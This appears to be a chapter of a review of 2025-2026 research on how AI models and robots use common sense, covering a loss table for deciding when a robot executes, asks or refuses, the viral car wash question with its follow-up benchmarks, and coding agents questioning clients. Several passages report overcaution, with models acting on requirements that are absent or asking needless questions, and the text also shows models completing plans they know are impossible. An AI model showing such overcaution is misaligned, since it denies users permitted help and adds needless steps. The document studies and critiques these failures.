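KnowNo treats all mistakes alike, although bringing the wrong snack is much less serious than setting fire to a microwave. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from what each mistake costs. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. Whoever runs the robot fills in a table of losses. Derner used this one:

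| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot multiplies each loss by the probability of that condition, adds up each row and takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose there is only one bowl on the counter. It looks like plastic, but the rim might be metal, so the program puts the instruction at 90% clear and 10% unsafe:

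- Execute: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 20) = 2.0
- Ask: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.1
- Refuse: (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 0) = 3.6

The robot asks even though it is 90% sure. When the only other possibility is that the instruction is unsafe, it goes ahead only if it is more than 18/19, or about 95%, sure. When the only other possibility is that the instruction is ambiguous, being 5/6, or about 83%, sure is enough.

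Asking a model the same question ten times doesn't help much in estimating the probabilities, because all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model. CATWAY therefore combines the ten answers with the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, using a formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions.

Derner tested this on written instructions with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, against 0.83 when a model simply chose between executing, asking and refusing. CATWAY didn't execute any of the 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted user insisted. But the simple method executed an unsafe instruction only once in 852 decisions, so small models already recognise most of these dangers. Nearly all of CATWAY's advantage came from avoiding less serious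 mistakes. It carried out only 72% of the clear instructions straight away, against 92% for the simple method. In two other kinds of workplace, a rule based on conformal prediction did as well as CATWAY.

The table of losses is itself a short specification, because somebody has to put a number on a private requirement: how much the household minds being interrupted. Writing the table's twelve numbers is still far easier than writing a rule for every bowl.

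### Judgement, eyes and hands

A robot can fail to clean up a spill in several ways. It might bring another drink and ignore the puddle, a failure of common sense. It might mistake a slice of cake for a sponge, a failure of perception. Or it might choose the sponge and drop it. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, so the most useful tests remove one source of failure.

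Mao and colleagues' results suggest that physical skill now limits household robots more than common sense does. Codex scored 38.3 for choosing the right object when it controlled the robot entirely through its own code, and 73.3 when it could also use the vision-language-action model. The same language model made the choice in both cases, so unless access to the second model also changed how it reasoned, many of the "reasoning" failures must have been failures to reach the right object. Even with explicit instructions, which leave little to infer, the best system scored only 42.5. Figure's robots likewise failed 44% of the time at household jobs that nearly any adult understands.

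Li and colleagues disagree. They call working out the unstated task a central bottleneck, and their evidence is good. Even with TaskGround, and with movement handled for it, GPT-5 failed between about a quarter and just over half of the tasks, depending on the simulator and the kind of task. In Luo, Fan and colleagues' *RoboBench* (2025), 18 models that can read images also had difficulty with indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty". Xu, Lan and colleagues go further in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026), claiming that current models can't think of cracking walnuts with a heavy book when there is no hammer. That is hard to reconcile with their own results, because their system takes much of its common sense from GPT-5 and planned correctly for more than 80% of such vague requests.

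These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, while the low scores for handling objects come from the strongest models of October 2026. A robot with a current model therefore probably has more trouble handling objects than judging what to do. Its judgement seems weakest at noticing what needs doing without a prompt. No system in Mao and colleagues' main comparison scored above 37.2 on this, although the test also requires the robot to walk around, see the objects and touch them.

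A robot's dexterity can also be improved. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by training its model further on them. In the air fryer experiment, better wording alone was enough. So some apparent clumsiness comes from how the people or programs that plan a task specify it to the model that carries it out. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help. When Mao and colleagues compared planners, the one that improved the vision-language-action models most wrote short, simple instructions, while Codex often specified which hand to use.

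## The car wash question: when known facts go unused

Judgement is easier to measure in a chatbot that only gives advice than in a household robot, which can also fail for many physical reasons. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots for advice about washing a car: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home.

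The question leaves out one requirement, that the car has to be at the car wash. Cyc's staff wrote down everyday facts like this one by hand. A Winograd schema at least identifies the pronoun in doubt, but nothing in the car wash question indicates that the car's location matters. So a model could get the question wrong because it lacks the fact, or because it has the fact and doesn't use it.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

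Wunderlich published a larger trial, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, four days after the original post. The trial was run through Opper, a company that gives customers access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 were never right.

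Most of the wrong answers were about saving fuel over a short distance. A few models came close to the missing fact but still answered incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that you might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Perplexity's model Sonar chose to drive on the single try, but its output justified this by claiming that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten tries it gave the same reason but chose walking every time. So a correct answer doesn't prove that a model took into account where the car was.

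The data company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose to drive, a much lower figure than Wunderlich had expected. Only seven of the models did better over ten tries. People had two buttons and no room to explain, so some of the rest may have tapped without reading, and others may have understood the question differently.

### Is the question fair?

Defenders of the models blamed the question. On the forum Hacker News, nozzlegear, wrs and glitchc (2026) raised the possibilities that the car was already at the car wash, or even that it was a toy. Walking could be sensible advice in either case.

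I don't think this ambiguity excuses many of the answers. If the car were already at the car wash, the person would need a second car to have any choice about driving. A model that accounted for the ambiguity could have included it in its reason, for example by recommending driving unless the car was already there. An answer about fuel economy suggests that the model took no account of the car's location.

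Another suggestion was that the chatbot should ask why the person is going. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly". It would also be unnecessary, since the person has already said they want to wash their car.

### Moving the car wash further away

A single question can't show how a model arrives at its answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore varied the distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, so that anyone can run it and read off the exact probability it gives to each possible next word. For every version of the question, they calculated a score:

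s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. At 100 metres, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, had an average score of +2.2, which makes walking about nine times as likely as driving. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six, with an average score of −2.4.

Li and colleagues then moved the car wash to 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about walking or driving to a coffee shop at the same distances. With coffee, the best answer depends on how far away the shop is. With the car wash it never does, because the car has to come along even if the car wash is next door. There are two ways the need for the car could affect a model's answer:

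- It could decide the answer. The car wash score would then be negative at every distance, and its curve would be flat.
- It could be one consideration among several. The car wash curve would then have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower by a roughly constant amount, δ, so that s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) + δ, with δ negative.

All seven models followed the second pattern. These are four of them:

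| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, first tested distance favouring driving | Car wash, first tested distance favouring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, for example, still favoured walking when the car wash was a kilometre away. The purpose of the trip had an effect, since the model favoured walking up to a longer distance when the trip was for coffee, but the effect was too small to outweigh the short distance. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the person needed petrol or a new tyre.

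The correlation between the car wash and coffee curves was at least 0.80 in every case, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. The fact that the car wash curve falls with distance at all is more informative.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer mainly because it rarely recommended walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Other results support this reading. In Wunderlich's trial, the same model recommended driving only once in ten tries, and it did badly on similar questions in a broader test by Li and colleagues.

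These measurements come from fairly small models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. A constant push toward the sensible answer can also be strong enough to produce it. When asked whether to carry a heavy purchase home on foot, four of the six models tested gave the sensible answer at every distance, although their curves still varied with distance.

### Which requirements models miss

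The broader test is the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. It has 500 questions, and in 142 of them a hidden requirement overrules an attractive shortcut, such as the nearest place or the cheapest option. Li and colleagues put them to 14 models in 2026 and sorted the results by type of requirement:

| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
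| Procedure | The shop has to be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | The petrol station has to offer tyre repairs | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | Nobody should drive on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The models handled most hidden requirements well. They did worst when something had to come along on the trip, which was the hardest type of question for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-OSS-120B got only 31.7% of these questions right. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% when the shortcut was very tempting to 84.3% when it was weak.

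*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) found a similar weakness using 100 brainteasers. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason did best overall, at 80.3%. The eight models averaged only 40% on questions of this type, but there were just five such questions, and two older models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, got none of them right.

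### A couch and a lamp

All these tests share a flaw. "Drive" is the right answer to the car wash question, so a model that always recommends driving gets full marks. To detect such a model, a tester also needs a question where the car doesn't have to be there, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 such pairs. The two versions of a question differ by one or a few words. In one pair, the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry. Changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem and changes the better answer. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. HOB's own car wash question seems to have failed this screening, since its number is on the list of rejected candidates.

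The measure that Li and colleagues use is called selectivity:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is how often the model chooses the action that respects the requirement when the requirement applies, and pR is how often it chooses the same action when the requirement is removed. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking scores 0 − 0 = 0.

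In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement (pA = 1.00), but in 18% of the cases without one, it acted as if there were one (pR = 0.18). Its selectivity was therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Its ordinary accuracy was 100%, but averaged over both versions, it was right (1.00 + 0.82) / 2 = 91% of the time.

These are some of the results from July 2026, with S calculated from unrounded figures:

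| | Requirement applies (pA) | Requirement absent (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models in the test followed requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well every model did. It also ranked the models in the wrong order, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on accuracy but fourth on selectivity.

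Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. But the gap is within the margin of error for the best four, and the raters had an advantage because the test pairs were selected based on the raters' agreement. I would call those four about as good as people at this task. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly worse.

Newer models may have been too cautious because the question had been famous for five months by then and they had learned to treat similar questions as tricks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models were about equally overcautious with all five types of requirement, including those unrelated to bringing a car. The raters also found the versions without the requirement slightly less natural, which might have made the models more cautious.

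Selectivity gives equal weight to the two mistakes, though they usually aren't equally bad. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to the car wash to get your car washed wastes the whole trip. A user might therefore reasonably prefer a cautious model. But needless caution has drawbacks too, especially in an agent that keeps preparing for problems that don't exist.

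The original weakness also remained. On the 16 pairs where something had to be brought along, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes when the requirement applied, but GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models chose to drive in only 46% of their answers on average.

### Carrying sand in a funnel

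*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly whether models have the knowledge they fail to use. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, each with distracting numbers, six on average. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time and for 8 yuan a trip. The user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

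Another user wants to study the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam that took place the day before yesterday. A model passes only if it points out the problem and declines to produce the plan or the total.

The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, passed 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues had rewritten each request to hide the problem better, tried it on one of four strong models, and kept it only if that model failed. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the four. The benchmark is therefore useful for studying how models fail, but it can't show how often they miss an impossible request in ordinary use.

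The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised no objection in 31.1% of cases, and in another 13.5% it pointed out the problem but did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, pointed out the problem and still did the calculation in 44.0% of cases. The strict scoring may explain some of these failures, since a model that warns about the funnel and then works out the number of trips for a bucket could count as having failed.

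Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but carried on anyway. Asked only whether the central claim was physically possible, without the story or the numbers, the models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. A smaller change, keeping the whole request but adding a warning that it might contain something impossible, worked in 99% of GLM-5.1's cases but only 60% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

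Wu and colleagues conclude that the misleading details suppress knowledge the models already have. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to, because they repeated the question only in cases where the model had already shown that knowledge. They didn't repeat it in the cases where the model never objected, and the knowledge might be missing in those.

An earlier experiment fills some of that gap. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, and the model recommended walking in all 20 tries. When Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but it doesn't contain the answer, and a model that didn't know how car washes work could not have used it.

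### Prompts that seem to help

If a model has the knowledge, the right instructions might get it to use it. Jo tried several additions to the prompt, with 20 tries for each:

| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The adviser instruction and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The adviser instruction and a four-step way of reasoning | 17 of 20 |
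| All of these | 19 of 20 |

The added facts included that the user was at home and that the car, a Honda Civic, was in the driveway. The model still recommended walking 14 times out of 20, although these facts left no doubt about where the car was. The four steps, taken from a method for answering interview questions, were to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, and they added no information about the car. With these steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and as getting the person there in the three failures.

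The order of the steps matters as well. In March 2026 Jo repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, 2026). The four-step prompt alone gave 100 correct answers out of 100. Inside the much longer prompt of a real interview-coaching product, the same four steps gave correct answers between 0% and 30% of the time, depending on the user profile. The longer prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, which seems to have made the model answer before reasoning. In one case it wrote "Short answer: Walk" and then went through the four steps, correctly identifying that the car had to be at the car wash.

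Wu and colleagues used a simpler instruction, which told models to check first whether the tools and conditions make the task possible. It raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that rejected everything would pass every time. Jo's test has the same problem, because "drive" was always correct.

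When Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on their pairs, most of the benefit disappeared. They told each of four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction brought a statistically reliable improvement, a rise of 0.04 in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break the goal into steps.

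A prompt can raise GPT-5.4's score on HOB without making the model better at telling whether a requirement applies. Asking it to list the conditions first raised the share of HOB questions it got right in all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the pairs, the same instruction hardly changed how often it respected real requirements, but it more often acted as if absent requirements applied, and its selectivity fell by 0.04.

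A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, did much more harm. It reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began to act as if the requirement always applied. Tests that used only questions with a real requirement would have shown almost no change.

Better prompts might still help, since Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each and didn't test Jo's four steps. Extra reasoning time doesn't reliably fix the problem. Hay told IBM that the models failing the car wash question were mostly small ones or had their reasoning mode switched off. But in Tang's tests, reasoning mode improved Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three percentage points overall, and made both worse on some types of question.

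### Models released since

The newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026. None of the studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The trend suggests that current models would do well on the original question. In February only five of 53 models answered it reliably, and by July Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were making no mistakes on a set of similar questions. But progress was uneven. In a small poll that Opper ran some time after GPT-5.4 came out in March, GPT-5.4 still recommended a five-minute walk to the car wash, while three rival models recommended driving.

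A correct answer to the famous version now proves very little. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said the example had spread so widely online that models had learned it. A tester would need new pairs of questions, including some where walking is the right answer, to find out whether a newer model uses the facts it has learned.

### Lacking a fact and not using it

There is strong evidence that models failed the car wash question because they didn't use what they knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed every time, then corrected itself almost every time after a hint. Other models mentioned driving through the wash in the same answer that recommended walking. Common sense, as defined here, includes applying knowledge without being prompted, so these models had only part of it.

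The excess caution is a subtler failure of the same kind. A model that recommends driving to buy a gift card has presumably learned that buying one doesn't require a car. It has also learned that such requirements often apply, but it doesn't reliably check whether this one does.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Somebody can supply a fact that a program lacks, but supplying more facts may do little if the program already has the fact it needs and doesn't use it, as with the Honda in the driveway. Stating the requirement itself does work. In CORE-100, Li and colleagues also tried versions with an added clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and every model then chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric made almost no difference.

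But a person can add such a clause only if they know which obvious fact the model will fail to use. People still have to spell out requirements, though far fewer than before, because models now apply most everyday ones without help. The remaining gaps are hard to predict, and people are badly placed to spot them because most wouldn't think to mention that a car wash needs a car.

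## The freelance software job: asking the client for what is missing

People who hire a freelance programmer rarely know which details the programmer needs, so a good programmer asks. Coding agents can ask too, and *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

### A hundred jobs from Upwork

Li and colleagues chose 100 software jobs for which the client had paid at least $4,000 and exchanged at least 20 messages with the freelancer. They left out design work, which is hard to test objectively. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the messages and listed the requirements that mattered, including some the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the tasks.

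A coding agent does each job in this order:

1. It receives the client's incomplete request and a folder of starting files.
2. It questions a simulated client, a language model that has the full list of requirements. Another model checks every reply before the agent sees it.
3. It decides when it has asked enough. After that it can't contact the client again.
4. It writes the software, which passes only if it meets every acceptance test.

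A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers written questions about what the client wants. There are 512 questions in total, about five per job. If the client runs a booking service, one question might be which cancellations qualify for a refund, and the tests would check that the program refunds only those.

The simulated client doesn't volunteer much information. If an agent asks for the whole specification at once, the client asks which part of the job the agent wants to discuss.

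These are five of the nine models tested:

| Model | Jobs passed | Score on questions about the requirements | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

With only 100 jobs, the differences among the top three are within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra helped to write the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage. It met 88.5% of the individual requirements, so its failures were often partial, but missing a single requirement fails the whole job.

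### What the answers were worth

To find out how much asking contributed, Li and colleagues gave two of the cheaper models the same 100 jobs under three conditions:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions first, then coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is what complete information was worth. Asking closed this much of it:

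- GPT-5.6 Luna: (49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43/69, or 62%
- GLM-5.3 Flash: (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34/66, or 52%

The 6% in the top row understates the model's unaided judgement. Without asking anything, GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements, although the starting files met none. It must have guessed these requirements or worked them out from the request and the files. But a job has about five requirements, so a model that meets about a third of them will seldom meet all five.

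The tests also depend on details that common sense can't supply. They run automatically, so the program must use the exact start command, input names and error codes written into them. If a test checks for a field called "refund_total" and the agent has named it "total_refund", the job fails, though a human client would probably not care, or would ask for a correction that takes a minute. The starting files contain some of these details, and the client gives others only if the agent asks. Some of the rise from 6% to 49% therefore comes from agents learning the right names, but the results don't show how much.

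The models also failed some jobs because the programming itself was difficult. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 jobs after asking its questions and 25 when given complete requirements. So about half of its remaining failures came from requirements it had not obtained or had misunderstood, and the other half from difficulty with the programming. The split was similar for GLM-5.3 Flash, which failed 61 jobs after asking and 29 with complete requirements.

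The agents could ask unlimited questions, but when they stopped asking, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. These figures exclude requirements the client had partly explained.

Even a full explanation of the requirements didn't always lead to a correct program. In one job, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that malformed records should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce an empty result. But its program began by converting its input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed record into a valid empty history, so the error never appeared.

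Rich and Waters had expected the conversation between user and machine to continue for the life of a program. Li and colleagues therefore also let the two cheaper models ask questions while they were coding. Pass rates fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that the models confused old assumptions with new answers. Stronger models might do better.

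The order of events in SWE-Clar also leaves no room for a client to work out requirements through conversation during the job. In the real Upwork jobs, about 69% of the requirements missing from the opening request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Where a client had changed a requirement along the way, the team used the final version. The simulated client therefore has every answer from the start, including any that the real client reached only after seeing an early version.

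### Vague clients and clients who change their minds

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReqClarifyBench, a benchmark built from 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The average request is about ten words long, but the full document behind it contains 193 separate requirements.

A model questions a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and then writes its own requirements document. For each of the 193 requirements, the document scores 1 if it covers the requirement correctly, 0 if it omits it and −1 if it contradicts it, and the final score is the average. Six models averaged 0.21 when they wrote the document straight from the request, and 0.49 when they asked questions first.

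Chen and colleagues based their simulated users on three kinds of people found in records of developers talking to coding agents. Experts answer in detail and keep to their goals. Vague users describe what they want in broad terms. Users of the third kind change their minds during the conversation.

| Average of six models | Expert | Vague user | User who changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that clarified at least one requirement | 45% | 18% | 21% |
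| Requirements clarified per question | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score of the document | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Models differed widely in how much they adapted to vague users. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with an expert but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague user. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with every user. Asking more questions can help here because the simulated vague user has the full document and reveals it slowly. A real client may not have decided what they want yet, and further questions would then only force a hasty choice.

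The models that asked the most productive questions didn't write the best documents. A third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions clarified something, compared with a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Gemini's documents scored 0.36 and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 0.73. This may be partly because these are averages per question, so a model's average is higher if it stops before its questions become less productive. A model also has to combine answers from many rounds and fill in whatever the user never mentioned. When the models wrote without asking anything, GPT-5.6 Sol's documents were already the best. It also played the user, so it may have found the answers easier to interpret than other models did.

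Running a model inside a coding agent had a similarly mixed effect. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex asked more productive questions than the same models on their own, but wrote worse documents, with scores falling by 15% and 24% when the users were experts. Chen and colleagues suggest having the model write the document on its own, then giving that document to the coding agent.

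They also had Codex build the software from three different starting points. Each row uses its own scoring method, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| | Request alone | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The middle column is surprising because the user supplied no extra information. Everything the document added was already in the model, but the model used it better after writing it down, much as the four-step prompt helped Claude with the car wash. Writing the document helped more than the questions did for games, but less for apps and websites.

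### Noticing that something is missing

The agents in both studies had instructions to ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell when they need to ask. The researchers took 500 reports of real bugs in open-source software, each detailed enough for an expert to fix the bug, and had a model write a shorter version that left out important details. Coding agents received one of the two versions and were allowed to ask questions.

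The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. The table shows the results for two kinds of instruction that did. A mild one said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Mild: failed to ask when needed | Mild: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask when needed | Strong: asked needlessly |
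|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Given the strong instruction, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every report, including the complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects, which suggests that it could often tell complete reports from incomplete ones but needed a strong instruction to act on the difference. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, yet it fixed bugs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes by correctly filling the gaps from what it already knew. The models date from 2024 or 2025, and the test counted only questions asked in the first three steps, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

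When the two Claude Sonnet models asked questions, they read the program's code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Other models asked immediately, sometimes for details that were in the files.

For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) altered 750 programming puzzles by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Agents then had to ask for what they needed, and most had the greatest difficulty with the vague terms.

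This is plausibly because a missing goal leaves an obvious gap in the text, whereas "clean up" reads like a complete instruction. The two researchers who read the patrol robot's instructions had the same trouble when each saw only one clear meaning and those meanings differed. A rule for when to ask, like the household robot's table of losses, helps only if the program assigns some probability to the other meaning.

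GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 89% of these puzzles when it had the missing information. When it guessed instead, it solved about 10% of those with a missing goal or condition and 7% of those with a vague term. The percentages are consistent with a set of 164 puzzles, so the gap between 10% and 7% is probably only five or six puzzles.

### Which questions are worth asking

Users soon tire of questions, so an agent should begin with those most likely to change the result. To find out which these are, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the information in bug reports into six kinds, such as error messages and software versions, and removed one to three kinds from each report. In 700 trials in which a coding agent asked no questions, its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

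To divide the credit among the six kinds, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned together. The difficulty is that one piece of information may be worth more or less depending on what else the agent has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither the error message nor the software version, 40% with the error message alone, 25% with the version alone, and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it arrives first and 25 if it arrives after the version. Its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. By the same method the version gets 7.5, and together they account for the full 30 points. In general:

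φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of kinds of information, and v(S) is the success rate when the agent has the kinds in the set S. The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and the fraction weights each set by the probability that exactly those kinds come before i in a random order. The study estimated v with models trained to predict the agent's success from what a report contained.

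The shares of the total credit were:

| Information | Share |
|---|---|
| What went wrong, such as the error message | 34% |
| How to carry out the repair | 18% |
| Software version and settings | 16% |
| Steps that reproduce the bug | 14% |
| What should happen instead | 11% |
| Outside documents | 7% |

The margins of error overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. It makes sense for error messages to come first, because an agent can often use them to find the right file. A stronger agent than the mid-sized one in this study might reproduce the error itself and need the message less. The order may not apply to the Upwork jobs, since software that doesn't exist yet has no error messages, and "what should happen instead" is most of what a new client has to explain.

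A question about an important subject doesn't help if the user can't answer it. Users can usually send a copy of an error message, but few could answer "What is the middleware execution order?" Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, and only 37% of GPT-5's questions met that test. As models asked more questions, the answerable share fell and the success rate levelled off.

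The team then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask varied questions that the user could answer, that the report didn't already answer, and that concerned the more valuable kinds of information. They compared it with larger models on 250 shortened reports, always using the same agent to fix the bugs:

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
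| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI closed 75% of the gap between the shortened and full reports, slightly more than GPT-5 did, and asked 41% fewer questions. Roughly a quarter of its questions were about error messages, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

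It is less clear that unanswerable questions do harm. When the team left answerability out of the training, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They concluded that unanswerable questions fill the agent's instructions with useless material. But the share of questions that were answerable had fallen only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, also asked answerable questions 34% of the time, yet its questions raised the success rate to 29.6%.

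### Writing the specification first

Many programmers now have the agent put the requirements in writing before it writes any code. This is called spec-driven development. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, studied it through 21 interviews, discussions on Reddit and 266 active software projects. The usual sequence is:

1. The developer describes what they want. The agent asks questions and drafts a specification in ordinary English, with the purpose, the expected behaviour and the conditions for accepting the result.
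2. The agent writes a plan for how to build it.
3. It breaks the plan into tasks.
4. It writes the code, along with tests to check it.

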